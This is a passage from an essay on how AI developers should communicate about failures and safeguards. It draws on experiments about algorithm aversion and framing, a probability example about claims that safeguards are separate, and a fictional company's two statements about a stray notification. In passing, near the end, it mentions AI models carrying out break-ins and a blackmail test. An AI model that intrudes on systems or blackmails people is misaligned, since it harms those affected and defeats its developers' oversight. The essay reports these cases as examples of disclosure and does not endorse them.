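People are more forgiving of a machine that they can see improving. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, and differed in their reliance only after seeing the advisers make mistakes. Showing that an adviser could learn removed the effect of having seen its mistakes. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 people on work ranging from tattoo design to law. The preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time.

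A developer could respond honestly to an embarrassing failure by publishing the error rate before and after a fix. The developer would have to test the model on new questions, since models can learn the answers to famous ones. If a filter on weapons advice failed, the developer should publish that filter's results.

A company can also soften people's reactions without improving anything. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that was testing how well it could spot applicants who would fail to graduate. Either a human or an algorithm missed 16 of the 30 who did fail. The text presented one of the two as the normal choice, saying that the college had used it for ten years, that about 85% of colleges used it and that the whole system depended on it. Participants then chose whether colleges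 should use the human or the algorithm in future. Another 605 people read a similar story about a company checking loudspeakers for defects.

| Story | Described as the normal choice | Chose the human after the human's errors | Chose the algorithm after its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | Human | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| College | Algorithm | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48.3% | 6.0% |
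| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7.2% | 30.7% |

The errors within each story were identical, so only the description can explain the change. People still judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than the human's, but they became much more willing to keep using the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues point out that this may be sensible, because something most of an industry has used for years probably works well enough and would be expensive to replace.

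An AI company could copy the technique by saying that everyone uses chatbots now and that all of them make mistakes. That would be a fair response to a spelling error, but it would be misleading about safeguards against catastrophe. Those safeguards have no long record of success, and their similarity to other developers' filters doesn't prove that they work.

### Saying that a failure has nothing to do with safeguards

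After a leak, a developer will want to say that its serious safeguards are unaffected. In the earlier illustration, a leak lowered an observer's credence in the safeguards from 0.70 to 0.44, but only to 0.61 if the observer thought that different staff, following different rules, guarded the model weights. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to convince people of this separation, whether or not it exists.

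Suppose an observer thinks the probability that the two systems are separate is 0.50. A company with separate systems would almost certainly say so, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. A company without them might also say so, out of ignorance or wishful thinking, with a probability of 0.80. The claim should then raise the observer's probability that the systems are separate only from 0.50 to 0.54. If outsiders are going to check the claim, a company without separate systems would be less likely to make it. If its probability of doing so drops to 0.20, the same claim should raise the observer's probability to 0.83. These numbers are invented, but they show why the prospect of a check matters more than firm wording.

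A developer can support the claim by answering the questions about whether a small failure predicts a large one. It should name the safeguard it means, since "our safeguards" could mean anything from a spam filter to the guards at a data centre. It should explain how that safeguard is separate from what failed, including whether the two share staff, software or rules for approving changes. It should also report what it has checked since the failure, because systems designed to be separate may not have been separate in practice.

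The claim is unsupported if the company makes it on the first day, before anyone has looked. At that stage, the company would do better to say, "We have found no connection so far, and we are still checking two systems." Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of the break-ins by its models because it had relied too much on the models' own reasoning. The claim is also weak if the company made it about an earlier failure of the same kind, or if its only evidence is that nothing terrible has happened.

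Sometimes the developer should not mention catastrophic risk at all. People laughing at a chatbot that miscounted letters are probably not thinking about biological weapons, and assuring them that the weapons filter works may make them start. A competitor's denial can backfire in the same way if people did not already suspect a problem. The developer should still answer if a journalist or an official asks. After a leak or a security failure, people are already asking, so saying nothing would look evasive.

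### Two statements about one mistake

Suppose that Pellwick, an invented AI developer, accidentally sends a test message to its users' phones in the middle of the night. It could put out a statement like this one:

> We are aware that some users may have received an unexpected notification. This was a minor technical glitch with no connection to the industry-leading safeguards that keep our AI safe. Safety is our highest priority, and we have taken steps to ensure that this never happens again.

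A better statement would be:

> At 3.12 on Tuesday morning we sent the words "TEST BANANA" to 2.1 million phones. We are sorry we woke people up. An engineer testing our notification tool picked the wrong list, and the tool let one person message everybody without a second approval. We learned of the mistake from complaints eleven minutes later. The tool now requires a second approval for any message to more than 1,000 people. The notification tool cannot change our filter on weapons advice, but both rely on the same approval system, so we looked at all 214 changes to the filter since January. A second person had approved every one. We have not yet checked our other safeguards. An outside auditor will repeat our check and publish the result by 30 June, whether or not it matches ours.

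The better version replaces "Some users may have received" with a number and a time. Anyone whose phone woke them already knows that it happened, and vague reassurance did badly in the vaccine experiments. The better version also apologizes, which suits a competence violation and has little downside for Pellwick.

The statement replaces "technical glitch" with a cause that other people can assess. Pellwick mentions the engineer's slip but puts as much weight on the tool that allowed it, because the tool is what the company can fix. It also admits that it heard about the mistake from its users. This admission may well lower trust. Brian the politician gained from explaining how his team had found the problem, but his explanation was flattering and Pellwick's is not. The admission still belongs in the statement because it shows how good the company is at noticing its own errors.

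The revised statement no longer promises that the failure will never happen again, since one more stray message would break that promise. Instead, it describes a specific change that Pellwick's staff or an auditor could confirm. It also leaves out "Safety is our highest priority", because every AI company would say that.

The largest difference is in what Pellwick says about its safeguards. In the poor version, it denies that they have any connection to the failure, which is false because the notification tool and the filter share an approval system. In the better version, it admits the link, reports that it checked the part that matters, and says what remains unchecked. Some readers will reasonably find this more worrying than a flat denial until the auditor reports. But a company whose audit might go badly would have been reluctant to promise to publish the results.

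Nobody has tested statements like these on people who are judging an AI developer's safeguards. Experiments on other subjects give some support to each choice, but the choices might work differently in combination. Many people would also read only a headline about the failure.

### Does better communication make anyone safer?

A reader could fairly object that this is advice on public relations. An apology doesn't repair a filter, and a company with terrible safeguards could hire someone to write a graceful apology. Several findings strengthen the objection. Calling an algorithm the normal choice made people keep it after it had missed more than half of the cases it was meant to detect, the accountant's lie did her almost no harm, and disclosing first worked when people didn't notice an attempt to persuade them. Developers who use such techniques well could calm the public without reducing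 the danger. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have had roughly that effect.

A developer's communication should bring trust into line with evidence that other people can check, which will sometimes mean less trust. One way to judge a response is to ask whether it would help a company with bad safeguards as much as a company with good ones. A polite apology or the remark that all chatbots make mistakes helps both about equally, so observers should give these almost no weight when they judge safeguards. A company with bad safeguards would lose by letting independent evaluators test its filter and publish the results, or by reporting every serious incident with its dates and causes.

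Honest reports can also make people safer directly. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that nobody had noticed. A vague statement about a security issue would have given Anthropic much less reason to look. Other companies and the public get most of this benefit, while the company that publishes gets the bad press, as Anthropic did over the blackmail test. Developers will probably publish too little if reporting is voluntary. A legal duty to report, like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would reduce the disadvantage of reporting before competitors do.

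Checkable evidence also has limits. Incident counts can mislead, as they do for airlines. Full details of an open gap in a weapons filter could help someone exploit it. That is a good reason to fix the gap before describing it publicly, but a developer can also use it as an excuse for never describing the gap. Independent evaluators depend on what the developer lets them see and publish, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A developer that cites an outside review should say who chose the reviewers, what they could examine and whether the company could stop them from publishing.
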